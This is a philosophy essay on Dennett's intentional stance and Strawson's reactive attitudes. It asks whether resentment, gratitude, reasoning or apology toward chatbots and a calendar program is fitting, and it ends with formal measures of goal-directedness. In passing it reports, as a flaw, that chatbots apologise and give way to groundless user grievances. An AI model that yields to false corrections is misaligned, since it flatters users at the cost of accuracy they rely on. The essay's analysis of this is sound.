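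Three decades later, MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, gave an example that illustrates Dennett's point rather well. Bloggs, a secret agent, hates classical music and has a family. He goes undercover as Joe, a bachelor who loves classical music. People who meet Joe can form an impression of him and presumably predict that he will accept a concert ticket. But Joe is not a second person. MacKay thought that a program that merely follows rules is like Joe, in that it has a personality but gives us no reason to think anyone is there. If Joe betrays a friend, Bloggs is the only person the friend can resent.

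Dennett's charge of conflation therefore seems a little unfair. MacKay's "personal aspect" and Strawson's participant attitude were from the start accounts of how people deal with one another. Neither man needed to believe that predicting people's behavior from their beliefs brings them into the moral community, and Strawson's remark about negotiating with people we view objectively suggests that he didn't believe it.

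Dennett was more convincing when he made the intentional stance a precondition of any moral stance. This looks too strong for morality as a whole, since a newborn baby in pain has a moral claim on us even though nobody predicts a newborn by asking what it would be rational for it to believe. But it holds for resentment and gratitude. The driver, for example, could resent her car only by ascribing a wish to it. Likewise, Ana would have to ascribe some sort of mind to the calendar program in order to resent it, though she can ascribe one without being committed to resentment.

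### An argument from quality of will

The hunter is consistent, but that doesn't settle whether resentment would be fitting. There is a serious argument, based on Strawson's own account of what resentment is about, that ascribing beliefs and desires does commit one to seeing it as fitting.

1. Resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of will that an action shows toward us.
2. An agent's quality of will toward us consists of its beliefs and desires about us, such as whether it wants to hurt us and whether it minds if it does.
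3. Anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a system ascribes beliefs and desires to it, and some of these may be about her.
4. In such cases she has therefore ascribed a quality of will toward her to the system.
5. So if her ascriptions are true, it is fitting for her to resent or thank the system.

If this argument works, Dennett's two choices are logically distinct only in the way that seeing a cliff edge is distinct from fearing it. A person could take the intentional stance without feeling resentment or gratitude, but she would already have accepted everything that makes those feelings appropriate.

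The problem is with the second premise. A chess computer wants to capture my queen, which is against my interests, but it bears me no ill will. A human opponent can also want my queen without ill will, so the explanation isn't that the computer is a machine. Or suppose a baker opens a shop across the street from mine, hoping to win over my customers and knowing that I will lose money if she succeeds. I may wish she had gone elsewhere, but I have nothing to resent as long as she competes fairly.

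A defender of the argument could define ill will more narrowly, as wanting someone's harm for its own sake or giving their interests no weight at all. This excludes the baker, who wouldn't burn down my shop to get my customers. But the tiger still fits the definition, because it gives the hunter's life no weight, even though it hasn't slighted him.

We still need a reason why the tiger ought to have cared. In Strawson's account, resentment rests on a demand for regard, and indifference matters only where someone can properly make that demand. I don't resent the millions of strangers who never think of me, but I would resent a friend who forgot that I was in hospital. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the person affected by the system can legitimately demand regard from it. With that premise, a defender can argue that indifference like the tiger's makes resentment fitting.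 But the intentional stance doesn't supply the premise, because we can work out what a thing will do without asking what anyone may demand of it.

One might object that this premise adds nothing, because Strawson wrote that making the demand simply is being prone to attitudes like resentment. But we can be prone to resentment even when it isn't justified, as when parents take a two-year-old's tantrum personally. If beliefs and desires were enough to make the demand legitimate, it would make no sense to exempt small children, who have both. Philosophers disagree about which capacities do make it legitimate.

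The argument is stronger when the ascribed beliefs and desires are richer. Suppose I predict that a colleague will take credit for my work because he remembers promising me the credit and would enjoy watching me lose it. I have already described him as someone who understands that I have a claim on him and is glad to flout it. Resentment then seems fitting, unless he turns out to have some exemption. So the commitment comes from what one ascribes to a system rather than from the stance itself. To predict the chess computer's moves, the player needs to ascribe only desires about pieces and checkmate, and adding spite wouldn't improve her predictions. Likewise, if Ana can predict her calendar program just as well by supposing that it ranks her manager's requests above hers, she has no reason to add that it holds her in contempt.

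Gratitude needs a different extra premise. We are often most grateful for things we could never have demanded, so a helpful aim doesn't have to meet a legitimate demand to count as good will. A farmer wants his pigs to eat well, and feeds them well, because he intends to sell them. They benefit, as he intended, but a pig that understood his motive would have no reason to be grateful. To defend the argument for gratitude, one would have to show that the system wants our good at least partly for our own sake.

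### If beliefs are only a convenience

The argument's conclusion also depends on the ascriptions being true, so Dennett's several accounts of what it means for them to be true matter a great deal here.

In some of his early work, Dennett was an instrumentalist. He treated beliefs and desires as tools for prediction, calling them "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus". He had a moral reason for this view. If being a believer required a particular kind of brain state or internal program, scientists might one day discover that people lack it, and therefore that nobody had ever believed anything or acted responsibly. On the instrumentalist view they could not discover this, because if we can predict a person's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, that is enough for the person to count as having them.

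If instrumentalism is right, the calendar program's wish to please the manager is only a device for predicting what the program will do, and nothing in the program could make Ana's resentment fitting. But the same would be true of the manager's wishes and of resentment toward the manager. An instrumentalist therefore can't excuse machines because their desires are fictions and still blame people, since he thinks people's desires are fictions of the same kind.

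Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, argued that our idea of ourselves as moral agents does not fit with instrumentalism. He called this a hunch for which he had little argument, but he found some support in a concession by Dennett. Dennett had allowed that some startling discoveries would upset our views about who is a moral agent, for example that some "people" are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asked why this should matter to an instrumentalist, since the puppets' behaviour is as predictable from beliefs and desires as before, and they therefore remain intentional systems. If we would nonetheless stop counting them as believers and moral agents, then the concept of belief that matters for morality can't be an instrumentalist one.

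The puppet example shows that successful prediction isn't enough, but we can explain it without accepting Stich's conclusion. The most likely reason we would stop resenting a puppet is that we would resent the Martians instead, just as Joe's friend should resent Bloggs. We would also make better predictions from what the Martians want, particularly about what will happen when their plans change. The example may therefore show only that we had ascribed the ill will to the wrong party.

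Stich's other criticism is that assuming perfect rationality rules out some good excuses. A perfectly rational intentional system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagined Oscar, a safety engineer whose job is to halt dangerous operations at a factory. Oscar's data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the factory exploded. Oscar therefore has an excellent excuse for not halting operations, but someone who assumed he believed every consequence of his data would conclude that he had known of the danger and let the explosion happen. Stich contrasted him with Otto, who had memorised the rule that a flashing red light means he must order an evacuation. Nobody would accept Otto's excuse that he saw the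 light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order.

Dennett can reply that a predictor starts from perfect rationality and then corrects for human limits. Stich thought this reply a clear improvement, but he preferred to drop the ideal and say that we measure other people against ourselves. On either view, moving from prediction to blame requires using the corrected beliefs. Whether Oscar showed disregard for the workers depends on what he realised, and it would be unjust to resent him on the basis of what an ideal reasoner in his place would have known.

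### If beliefs are patterns

By 1991, when he published *Real Patterns*, Dennett had a more realist account. According to Puttergill's master's thesis at Rhodes University, *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* (1997), the account holds that data contain a pattern if someone can transmit them more briefly than by listing every item. For example, "the even numbers from zero to infinity" is a short description of an endless list. The data can contain some errors, or noise, and still have a pattern, as long as describing the pattern and the errors together takes less space than the full list.

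Dennett's main illustration was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every tick, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three is alive, and every other cell is dead. Anyone who applies this rule to each cell can predict the whole grid perfectly. But certain shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid, and an observer who recognises one can predict roughly where it will be later without calculating any cells. She may be wrong if something collides with the glider, but she saves a great deal of calculation. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in people's behaviour. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would miss these patterns, and a human who predicted people's behaviour from their beliefs would seem to them to be doing magic.

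On this account, ill will can be real. Imagine a colleague who mislays only my messages, interrupts only me and praises my work to my face while disparaging it to others. His movements have little in common physically, but his desire for me to fail unites them. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, made this kind of unity the test for ascribing beliefs and desires at all. If a sea creature's feeding consists entirely of waving its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we should not say that it wants food. If an animal gets food in many different ways in response to many different cues, we may have to mention food to say what its behaviour has in common, and then the ascription is legitimate.

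A single act can belong to such a pattern. Whether a man trod on my hand out of contempt depends partly on what he would have done in other circumstances, for example if the hand had belonged to someone he respected.

Bennett also distinguished the question of whether statements such as "he believes that the hand is there" are true from the question of whether there are items called beliefs inside him, which critics of Dennett tend to confuse. Resentment seems to require only that the statements are true. When I resent the man who trod on my hand, I suppose that he knew it was there and didn't care, but I have no view about how his brain stores that knowledge. So even if Stich is right that the beliefs that matter to morality aren't fictions, it doesn't follow that they are separate inner states.

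Puttergill argued that Dennett's method is a "pseudo-intentional stance", too thin to support judgments of responsibility, and that we make these judgments from what he called the folk stance. To take the folk stance toward an agent, we have to think that its beliefs and desires really cause what it does, that it believes its conduct is up to it, and that no mechanistic explanation of its behaviour is available. Machines automatically fail the last condition, but so do human beings if the brain is a mechanism. Puttergill offers little reason to accept this condition apart from the intuition that mechanism removes responsibility, which Dennett's desk calculator was meant to undermine.

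The requirement about causes is more persuasive. In Puttergill's example, a woman called Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. In one version she has an epileptic seizure, and in another she covets the vase, knows she will never own it and doesn't want anyone else to. We can combine the two by supposing that Josephine is about to smash the vase out of spite, but then has a seizure and drops it. Someone who knew about her spite would have correctly predicted that the vase would end up in pieces. But she didn't break it out of spite, and its owner shouldn't resent her for breaking it, though he might well resent what she was planning.

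An instrumentalist who cares only about correct predictions can't easily explain this. Dennett's account of patterns explains it better, because a pattern covers what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen. Josephine would have dropped the vase during the seizure whatever she wanted, so her desire doesn't explain the fall. Resentment is therefore fitting only if the desire we ascribe explains the injury as well as predicting it.

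In some cases, whether a system has a belief or desire may depend on whether we take these to be patterns in behaviour or inner causes of it. Dennett imagined a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act as she does. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like, but Sally's are quite different. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, all three have the same ones, and if Mary is spiteful then so are Ruth and Sally. Stich held that beliefs are internal states which help cause behaviour, and that we count two people as sharing a belief when their states are similar enough for the purpose at hand. On his view, Sally might not be spiteful, depending on how she works.

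### Is the moral choice free?

Dennett held that the choice of moral commitment, like the choice to take the intentional stance, is relative to a person's ends and desires and "not provably right or wrong". If so, Ana could treat her program as a person or as a tool, and nobody could prove either choice wrong.

Bennett's test casts doubt on this for the intentional stance. If we may ascribe wants only where they unify behaviour that no simpler explanation unifies, then ascribing them to the sea creature is a mistake. Bennett suggested that Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound more permissive about these ascriptions than he is.

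It is even harder to believe that the moral choice is free, and Dennett's own essay contains evidence that it isn't. He imagines a man called Tom in whom someone has planted the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thought that familiar principles settle whether Tom is responsible for what he does as a result. In one version, Tom is baffled when asked for the brother's name and soon realises that he was an only child. This Tom is responsible for any rash deed, because he should have examined the belief before acting on it. In another, he has a whole set of false memories supporting the belief, and he is excused if a reasonable person taking normal care would not have uncovered the fraud. In a third, he insists that he is an only child and also has a brother, and he is excused as insane. These verdicts are about what is true of Tom, and they don't vary with the ends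 and desires of the person judging him.

MacKay too came to describe recognizing persons as something we can get wrong. He said that it is a matter of "commitment" rather than strict deduction, and that a human appearance calls for this commitment at first sight. But he added that we occasionally make it and are let down, as when we ask a policeman for directions and he turns out to be a waxwork.

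Strawson denied that we choose the participant attitude. He compared our commitment to it with our commitment to induction, or expecting the future to resemble the past, a commitment he described as "original, natural, non-rational (not irrational)" and as something we could not give up. This is compatible with Dennett's view, because Strawson was talking about the whole framework of attitudes, while Dennett was talking about the choice to include a particular system. A gambler who can't give up induction can still learn that a run of red at roulette is no evidence about the next spin. In the same way, Ana can't give up resentment altogether, but she can conclude that it is out of place toward her calendar program. Strawson leaves her less freedom than Dennett does, because she needs a reason that concerns the program, not just her own purposes.

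The psychological and practical senses of "commit" remain. Dennett conceded that the psychological pull may be irresistible, and experiments can measure how strong it is in different people. If someone can't resist it, calling her moral commitment a choice is odd, but her inability to resist wouldn't make her resentment fitting.

Taking the intentional stance doesn't make resentment or gratitude practically necessary either. The hunter and the chess player can keep predicting well without resenting anything. Strawson bases his claim that nobody could view everyone objectively on what people need from one another. Ana can manage her calendar program with complete detachment for years while still thanking, resenting and forgiving the people at home.

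## Does reasoning with a language model already make one a participant?

Ana can manage her calendar program with complete detachment as long as she only gives it instructions and predicts what it will do. But people also argue with language models every day. Suppose Ana asks the program how many hotel nights to book if she arrives on 20 February 2028 and leaves on 5 March. It answers thirteen. She types that 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days. The program replies that she is right and needs fourteen nights, and it apologises for the mistake.

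Ana seems to have reasoned with the program, since she gave it a reason and it switched to the answer that the reason supports. Strawson wrote, in the lecture that Watson reprinted, that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you can "at most pretend" to reason with him. If he is right and Ana did reason with the program, she was already a participant before any question of resentment came up. Otherwise, she was pretending to reason with it, or Strawson's claim is too strong.

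Strawson was writing about attitudes to human beings, and he didn't define "reason with". He must have meant more than giving someone a relevant fact, because he thought we can negotiate with a person we view objectively, and police negotiators routinely give hostage-takers relevant facts.

### Arguments and shouts

In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that, roughly, something counts as a reason if one argues against it. He rejects the further claim that nobody can argue with a chain of causes, because presenting an argument is itself a cause. Doing so moves the air and the listener's eardrums, and has important effects deep in their brain. An argument won't divert a cannonball, but intentional systems are the sort of thing that incoming information affects.

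But it matters how the words produce their effect. If I sneak up behind you and yell "flinch, please!", you will flinch, but you won't be obeying my request, because any loud noise would have worked as well.

Ana's correction might have worked like the shout. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes chatbots as prone to apologise merely because a user has expressed a grievance, even a groundless one. Ana can test for this by wrongly insisting on fifteen nights. If the program gives way again, she probably never reasoned with it, whatever her attitude was. If it explains why fifteen is wrong, the content of her first message is more likely to have changed its answer.

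On this understanding, Ana can reason with the program if it responds differently to good reasons than to bad ones, whether or not she could ever resent it.

### Telling and trusting

One might object that Ana told the program something, rather than just exposing it to a fact, and that telling seems to involve some sort of relationship.

Dennett's answer draws on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who analysed what it is to mean something by an utterance. As Dennett summarises it, a person who communicates with A intends A to respond in some way, to recognise this intention, and to respond because of that recognition. If I leave a bank statement on the kitchen table for my husband to find, I intend him to learn that we are overdrawn, but I haven't told him so, because he can learn it without realising that I wanted him to.

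Dennett pointed out that we can rely on a creature's rationality without communicating with it. You can throw rocks at a tiger, or at a person whose language you don't speak, to make them go away. This works because they would rather not be hit, and it is marginal communication at best. He concluded that communication is one kind of interaction we can attempt while taking the intentional stance, rather than a separate stance above it. We can attempt it when we think the other party can recognise what we intend.

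Grice's conditions also explain why communication requires trust. If nobody in a community trusted anyone else, the intentions they describe would regularly fail. Dennett thought this helps explain why people feel that everyone they can talk to belongs to the moral community. But he held that "Reason, not regard, is what sets off the Intentional from the mechanistic", and he drew only a practical conclusion, that if A can communicate, you can influence A very effectively by making yourself trustworthy in A's eyes, "by hook or by crook".

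Ana's correction requires even less trust than Dennett's account suggests. When she tells the program that her flight lands at noon, her word is its only evidence. But when she points out that 2028 is a leap year, she wants the program to change its answer because February has 29 days that year, not because she wants it to. Grice noted in 1969 that arguments are a problem for his third condition, because someone who argues from premises expects the listener to be persuaded by them.

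Dennett's reply leaves out a fuller sense of reasoning, in which each person is ready to be moved by what the other says. Strawson may have had this sense in mind. Imagine a swindler who wins a pensioner's confidence by giving her sound investment advice for a year. His reasons are good and she understands them, so he isn't pretending to give reasons. But he is pretending if he lets her think they are deciding together what to do with her money, because nothing she says will change his plan to steal it.

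Ana is willing to change her mind. She would have accepted thirteen nights if the program had shown that her flight lands after midnight and she therefore needs no bed on the 20th. But this willingness doesn't make her a participant, since people also accept corrections from spreadsheets and satellite navigation. Two-way reasoning about a factual question requires only that she treat the other party as a possible source of good reasons.

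Strawson's claim is more plausible when two people are working out what they owe each other. Suppose Ana and her brother are discussing which of them should look after their mother. If she regards his objections only as obstacles to his agreement, she is managing him, even if all her arguments are sound. To reason with him in the fuller sense, she has to accept that he may make claims on her. So Strawson is right about some reasoning between people, but his claim is too strong for the leap year example.

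### Was Ana pretending?

Magnus and colleagues discuss the philosopher Fintan Mallory's proposal that people who use chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe. It relies on Kendall Walton's distinction between two kinds of pretence. A child who climbs on the sofa and pretends it is a fire engine is interested in the imaginary fire engine, and a bathtub would do just as well. But if a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you go along with the story of a hunter in the sky in order to find a real patch of stars. Mallory thinks we can similarly treat a chatbot's output as though someone had asserted it, and learn something true about the world. We needn't be conscious of pretending, just as few people who look for Orion's belt think about the hunter.

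Ana may, as this account says, be pretending that somebody is telling her "fourteen nights", but it doesn't follow that she is pretending to reason. An actor who argues on stage about the length of February wins or loses the argument as the script requires, whether or not his premise is true. Ana wants her argument to succeed only if 2028 is a leap year, because otherwise she will book the wrong number of nights.

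A nurse who "reasons" with a delirious patient to keep him calm is a better example of what Strawson had in mind. She sounds as if she is offering him reasons, but she has no hope that he will follow them. A parent who argues with a three-year-old about bedtime is an intermediate case. Strawson saw such dealings with children as rehearsals for relationships between full participants. The parent hopes that the child will one day argue back properly and hold her to her own promises, but Ana isn't trying to develop her calendar program in this way. So she doesn't need pretence to correct a date, whatever its value as a lasting attitude toward AI.

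### Holding a program to what it has said

The remaining possibility is that Ana did become a participant by arguing with the program. One argument for this is that she addressed it. Dennett quotes the philosopher J. E. Llewelyn on people who assert that we could do without the intentional stance altogether. Llewelyn thought that by asserting this, they imply that the objective attitude can't be the only appropriate one toward the person they are addressing, "if only oneself". If every assertion implies this, Ana gave up a wholly objective attitude as soon as she typed her correction.

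But Llewelyn's qualification allows that Ana may be reasoning with herself. Some programmers look for mistakes by explaining their code line by line to a rubber duck. They address the duck, and their reasoning is real, but only they follow it. Unlike the duck, Ana's program can answer her, so we still need to ask whether its answers change her relationship to it.

A better argument starts with Ana correcting the program. When a chess computer makes a move its opponent didn't expect, the opponent has made a wrong prediction. But Ana held the program to a norm, because she treated it as having made the mistake and as having reason to take its answer back.

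In "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996), the philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used the term "conversational stance" for the attitude of people who discuss what to believe. Such people assume that there are norms about what to believe on the question, and that each of them can recognise what those norms require and respond accordingly. When one of them gets something wrong, the others assume that he could have got it right, and so think it worth correcting him. They therefore treat him as in some sense responsible for what he believes.

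McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, applies a similar idea to folk psychology, the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs and desires. On what she calls the standard view, people use these ascriptions to find out about existing states of mind. She defends a regulative view, on which people also use them to shape their own and each other's minds according to shared norms. De Bruin describes a similar position, on which ascribing mental states to others is mainly a regulative practice and only secondarily a means of prediction.

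Suppose a man tells his friends he thinks flying is wrong. They expect him to go on holiday by train, and if he books a flight, they will tease him or ask him to explain. He knows this, so he either takes the train or admits he has changed his mind. His friends can predict him well partly because they and he both hold him to what he said. Dennett's chess player also measures her opponent against a norm of rationality, but only to predict its moves, and she doesn't urge it to play better.

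Ana's correction does regulate the program to some extent. The input for a chatbot's next answer includes its earlier exchanges with the user, so if she then asks how long she will need a parking space, it will probably count February correctly. But the man who disapproves of flying also monitors himself, and he and his friends hold each other to their opinions.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom put this mutual practice at the centre of his theory of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994). *Making ‘Reasons’ Explicit*, a study of his theory, identifies commitment and entitlement as its two basic notions. Someone who asserts something commits himself to it and to what follows from it, and others may ask whether he is entitled to it. Brandom calls keeping track of these commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

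Brandom criticised Dennett for starting from simple intentional systems, which others can interpret as having beliefs and desires but which don't interpret anyone themselves. A hunter can ascribe beliefs to a tiger only because he already understands what it is to believe something and what follows from believing it. The tiger's beliefs depend on the hunter's practice of ascribing them, so they can't explain how the hunter comes to have beliefs. Dennett would answer that no kind of belief is more basic than the tiger's. But if Brandom is right, predicting a system's behaviour from the beliefs we ascribe to it doesn't show that the system takes part in giving and asking for reasons.

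Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model. The human decides whether an output is correct and answers for what happens if someone acts on it, and the output has no standing until a human takes it up. On this view, "thirteen nights" was wrong, but the program broke no commitment, because it had never made one. Fenoglio thinks the same would hold for a more capable model, because what matters is a system's position in a practice, not what it can do. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

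Fenoglio's point about uptake is weaker than it looks, because a hotel clerk who tells Ana that she needs fourteen nights has corrected her even if she ignores him. Fenoglio therefore has to explain why a program's correction should depend on her response when the clerk's doesn't. His point about accountability is more convincing. If the clerk gives her the wrong number, the manager can reprimand him, and he can feel ashamed. If the program gives her the wrong number, Ana may lose her room and the developer may lose a customer, but it is hard to see what the program loses. Even so, she may stop relying on it for dates, much as she would stop taking the clerk's word.

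Suppose the program later points out that Ana's plan to check out after thirteen nights conflicts with what she said about the leap year. It would then seem to be keeping track of her commitments. Fenoglio would reply that no behaviour could show that the program had a position in the practice. He designed his criterion that way, but it means Ana can't settle the matter by watching what the program does.

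Ana may not have to settle the question, because "participant" can mean two things here. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that some exchanges with machines are neither mere tool use nor full social interaction. They call these minimal joint actions, in which both sides contribute to a goal but only the human is a full moral agent. They propose a new stance for such cases, partly because some people take the intentional stance to imply that a system is morally responsible, though they note that Dennett didn't think so. If Strasser and Wilby are right, Ana and the program may both be participants in planning her trip. But a participant in Strawson's sense is involved in a relationship in which resentment and gratitude have a place, and planning a trip together doesn't require that.

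### Consistency and good will

When Ana corrects the program, she holds it to norms of consistency and evidence. If that amounted to demanding good will from it, her correction would make her a participant in Strawson's sense.

Reasoning with a language model doesn't by itself make one a participant, as the example of a detective questioning a suspect shows. She notices that his alibi conflicts with the train ticket in his pocket and presses him until he admits that he was in town. She holds him to consistency and evidence more strictly than most friends hold each other. But she may want nothing from him except the truth about where he was, and she tests his answers because she doesn't count on his honesty or good will. A historian can likewise point out a contradiction in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* without demanding any regard from Hobbes, who died in 1679.

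In ordinary conversation, we usually demand more than this. Suppose Ana asks a colleague how many nights to book, and he says thirteen without looking up from a football match. If she loses a room because of his mistake, she may resent him for not bothering to think about it. If he had counted carefully but forgotten that 2028 was a leap year, his answer would be just as wrong, but she would have little to resent. Her resentment would be a response to his indifference to her, which failed to meet her demand for regard.

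Pettit and Smith might say that even the careful colleague could have got the answer right, and so is responsible for his mistake. He is responsible in the sense that it is reasonable to correct him. But Strawson thought that to demand good will from someone is to be prone to resentment and similar attitudes. Ana's demands on her program may consist only in her readiness to correct it, check its answers and stop using it if they don't improve.

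### Respect that goes one way

People who argue with chatbots often also say please and thank you, ask for advice and complain to them. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that many such exchanges offend the user's own dignity.

Their argument builds on Stephen Darwall's account of respect between persons. Respecting someone in this sense means recognising his authority to make claims on you, and it presupposes that he can recognise the same authority in you. They argue that a chatbot can't recognise this authority because it has no moral attitudes and can't respond to moral reasons. A user who treats it as a fellow moral agent therefore grants it an authority over her that it can't grant her in return. They regard this as an act of submission and so a failure of self-respect.

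They illustrate this with the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Having to treat a horse's "opinions" as those of an equal would have humiliated the senators. Similarly, thanking a toaster as a joke is harmless, but it would be different if your employer required you to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep your lunch fresh. They think chatbots are worse than the horse in one way, because chatbots appear to return people's respect and so invite them to offer more.

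Van der Rijt and colleagues see nothing wrong with asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo, and they would presumably say the same about asking it to count hotel nights. But if Ana asks it to rearrange her week so that she gets more work done without neglecting her family, they think she presupposes that it has a moral view of what counts as neglect. They think asking for personal advice is worse, because people who give advice take some responsibility for it and may deserve gratitude or resentment depending on how it turns out.

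The best reply is that someone can rely on a judgement without submitting to an authority. Ana might also take advice about family life from a book by a long-dead author, who can't recognise her as a person any more than the program can. She grants the program no claim on her, since she doesn't think she owes it an explanation if she closes its window halfway through an answer. Van der Rijt and colleagues describe users as treating a chatbot as an equal, with beliefs, desires, opinions and moral capacities, but a user can ascribe opinions to a chatbot without treating it as an equal. They concede that the risk may be smaller for a user who treats the chatbot purely as a device for retrieving information, though they doubt how many people can keep this up.

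One-sided respect isn't always degrading, either. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose work on apologies Magnus and colleagues discuss, imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it. The dog can't recognise his moral authority, but he thinks the apology would still have much of its usual meaning for him, and he doesn't seem to demean himself by making it. One could object that Smith had let the dog down, whereas nobody lets a program down by leaving out "please". But then a user who says "please" is at worst mistaken about what the program is owed, rather than submitting to it.

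The argument is most convincing about complaints. A passenger who complains to a train company usually wants not only a refund but also a sincere acknowledgement that the company treated her badly. A helpdesk worker reading from a script may fail to give her one, but he could put the script down and do so, whereas van der Rijt and colleagues think a chatbot never could. If the company makes her complain to a chatbot, it denies her an acknowledgement that it may owe her. But then the company has disrespected her, just as Caligula humiliates the senators in the story of the horse, and she needn't have failed to respect herself.

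### The program's apology

Ana's program apologised when it conceded that she was right. Magnus and colleagues argue that such apologies are empty, even when they suit the occasion. In one example from October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that relying on one of its answers had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be. In another, a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, and Gemini attributed this to "a subconscious bias on my part".

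They compare these replies with an ideal that Smith calls a categorical apology. Someone who makes one accepts responsibility for the wrong, regrets it, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to do it again, among other things. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded message apologising for the delay while you wait on hold. They argue that a chatbot's apology is at most like the recording, though it uses more words. An apology expresses the speaker's own attitudes, and a program doesn't acquire any by repeating first-person language from its training text. Similarly, when you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that he is angry, not that you are. They also think that repairing a relationship, as apologies do, requires an agent that can recognise the other person's moral standing and decide to change.

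In their view, Mallory's make-believe doesn't help here. Ana learns something about her booking if she pretends that the program has asserted that she needs fourteen nights, but she learns nothing about the world outside the pretence if she pretends that it is sorry.

The best reply builds on their concession that a better chatbot's apologies could give users useful information. Such a chatbot might apologise only for real mistakes, apologise more profusely for serious ones than for trivial ones, and signal credibly that it would avoid similar errors. For example, Ana's program might store a note to check for leap years and consult it the next time she plans a trip. "I apologise, I'll check for leap years in future" would then give her good reason to rely on it again, and one purpose of apologies is to restore trust.

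But a newspaper can restore its readers' trust by printing a correction, without expressing any remorse. If the program's apology does no more than that, "Correction: fourteen nights" would do just as well, without the word "apologise". Ana would lose nothing, because she can accept the correction without forgiving anyone. A user who does resent the program is worse off, because accepting its apology would mean giving up her resentment over a change of heart that, if Magnus and colleagues are right, never happened.

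## Are language models best predicted as agents?

Ana has been predicting her calendar program's behavior by attributing wants and beliefs to it. But people talk about watches and printers in the same way, so the habit doesn't show that this is the best way to predict the program. Dennett thought the success of the intentional stance was an objective matter, and researchers have since tried to measure it by using the stance to make numerical predictions and checking them against what a system does.

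### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. To describe it as a device, one gives a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it". To describe it as an agent, one gives a goal and expects whichever outputs would best achieve it. Nobody knows in advance which rule or goal is the right one, so each description averages over many candidates. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour was on each description, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If she began by thinking the two descriptions equally likely, the result is

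$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent and $M_d$ is its probability if the system is a device.

Suppose Ana writes down which meetings her program moved last week. If that exact list had a probability of 0.02 under the agent description and 0.001 under the device description, and she considered the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that the program is an agent is 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or about 0.95. Both probabilities for the list are low, as they would be for almost any exact list, but only their ratio affects the result.

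Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the device description, the triangle chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. On the agent description, it was heading for one of the balloons but could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than a hundred million times as probable on the device description. On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. That path was still much more probable on the agent description, because the balloon was hard to reach.

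The result depends on what kinds of agent the observer has considered. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have judged it a device, but once the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description fitted far better. The method can also favor one description when neither fits well. For example, when the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave the device description a probability of 0.92.

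A system that only reacts to its inputs can still be easier to predict as an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, includes a neural network that maps a board position directly to a move. Writing out the rule this network follows would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The description "it wants to win" is much shorter, and anyone who knows Go can use it to predict the network's moves.

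Orseau and colleagues present the device description as a counterpart of the physical stance and leave out the design stance. But a rule such as "turn when there is a wall in front" doesn't describe what the triangle is made of, so it seems closer to Dennett's design stance. Nobody predicts a chatbot's replies by tracking electrons through a chip, so for language models too, the serious alternative to the intentional stance is a description of what training has made them do.

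### Better than a guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. They measured how much it helps. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Their score for how strongly the mouse is directed toward the cheese is, in simplified form,

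$$\text{score}=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(\text{choice})-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what the mouse does, and $\pi(\text{choice})$ is the probability that a prediction based on the goal gave to the option the mouse took. The goal yields a range of predictions, from a mouse that always reaches the cheese, through one that wanders at random, to one that always runs away from the cheese. The score uses the one that best fits the mouse's behavior. If the mouse makes several decisions, their gains are added.

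Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction then gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, and the average logarithm is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Someone guessing blindly gives each side 0.5 and averages ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference, about 0.37, is the mouse's score, in units called nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its record is just as unlikely to be an accident.

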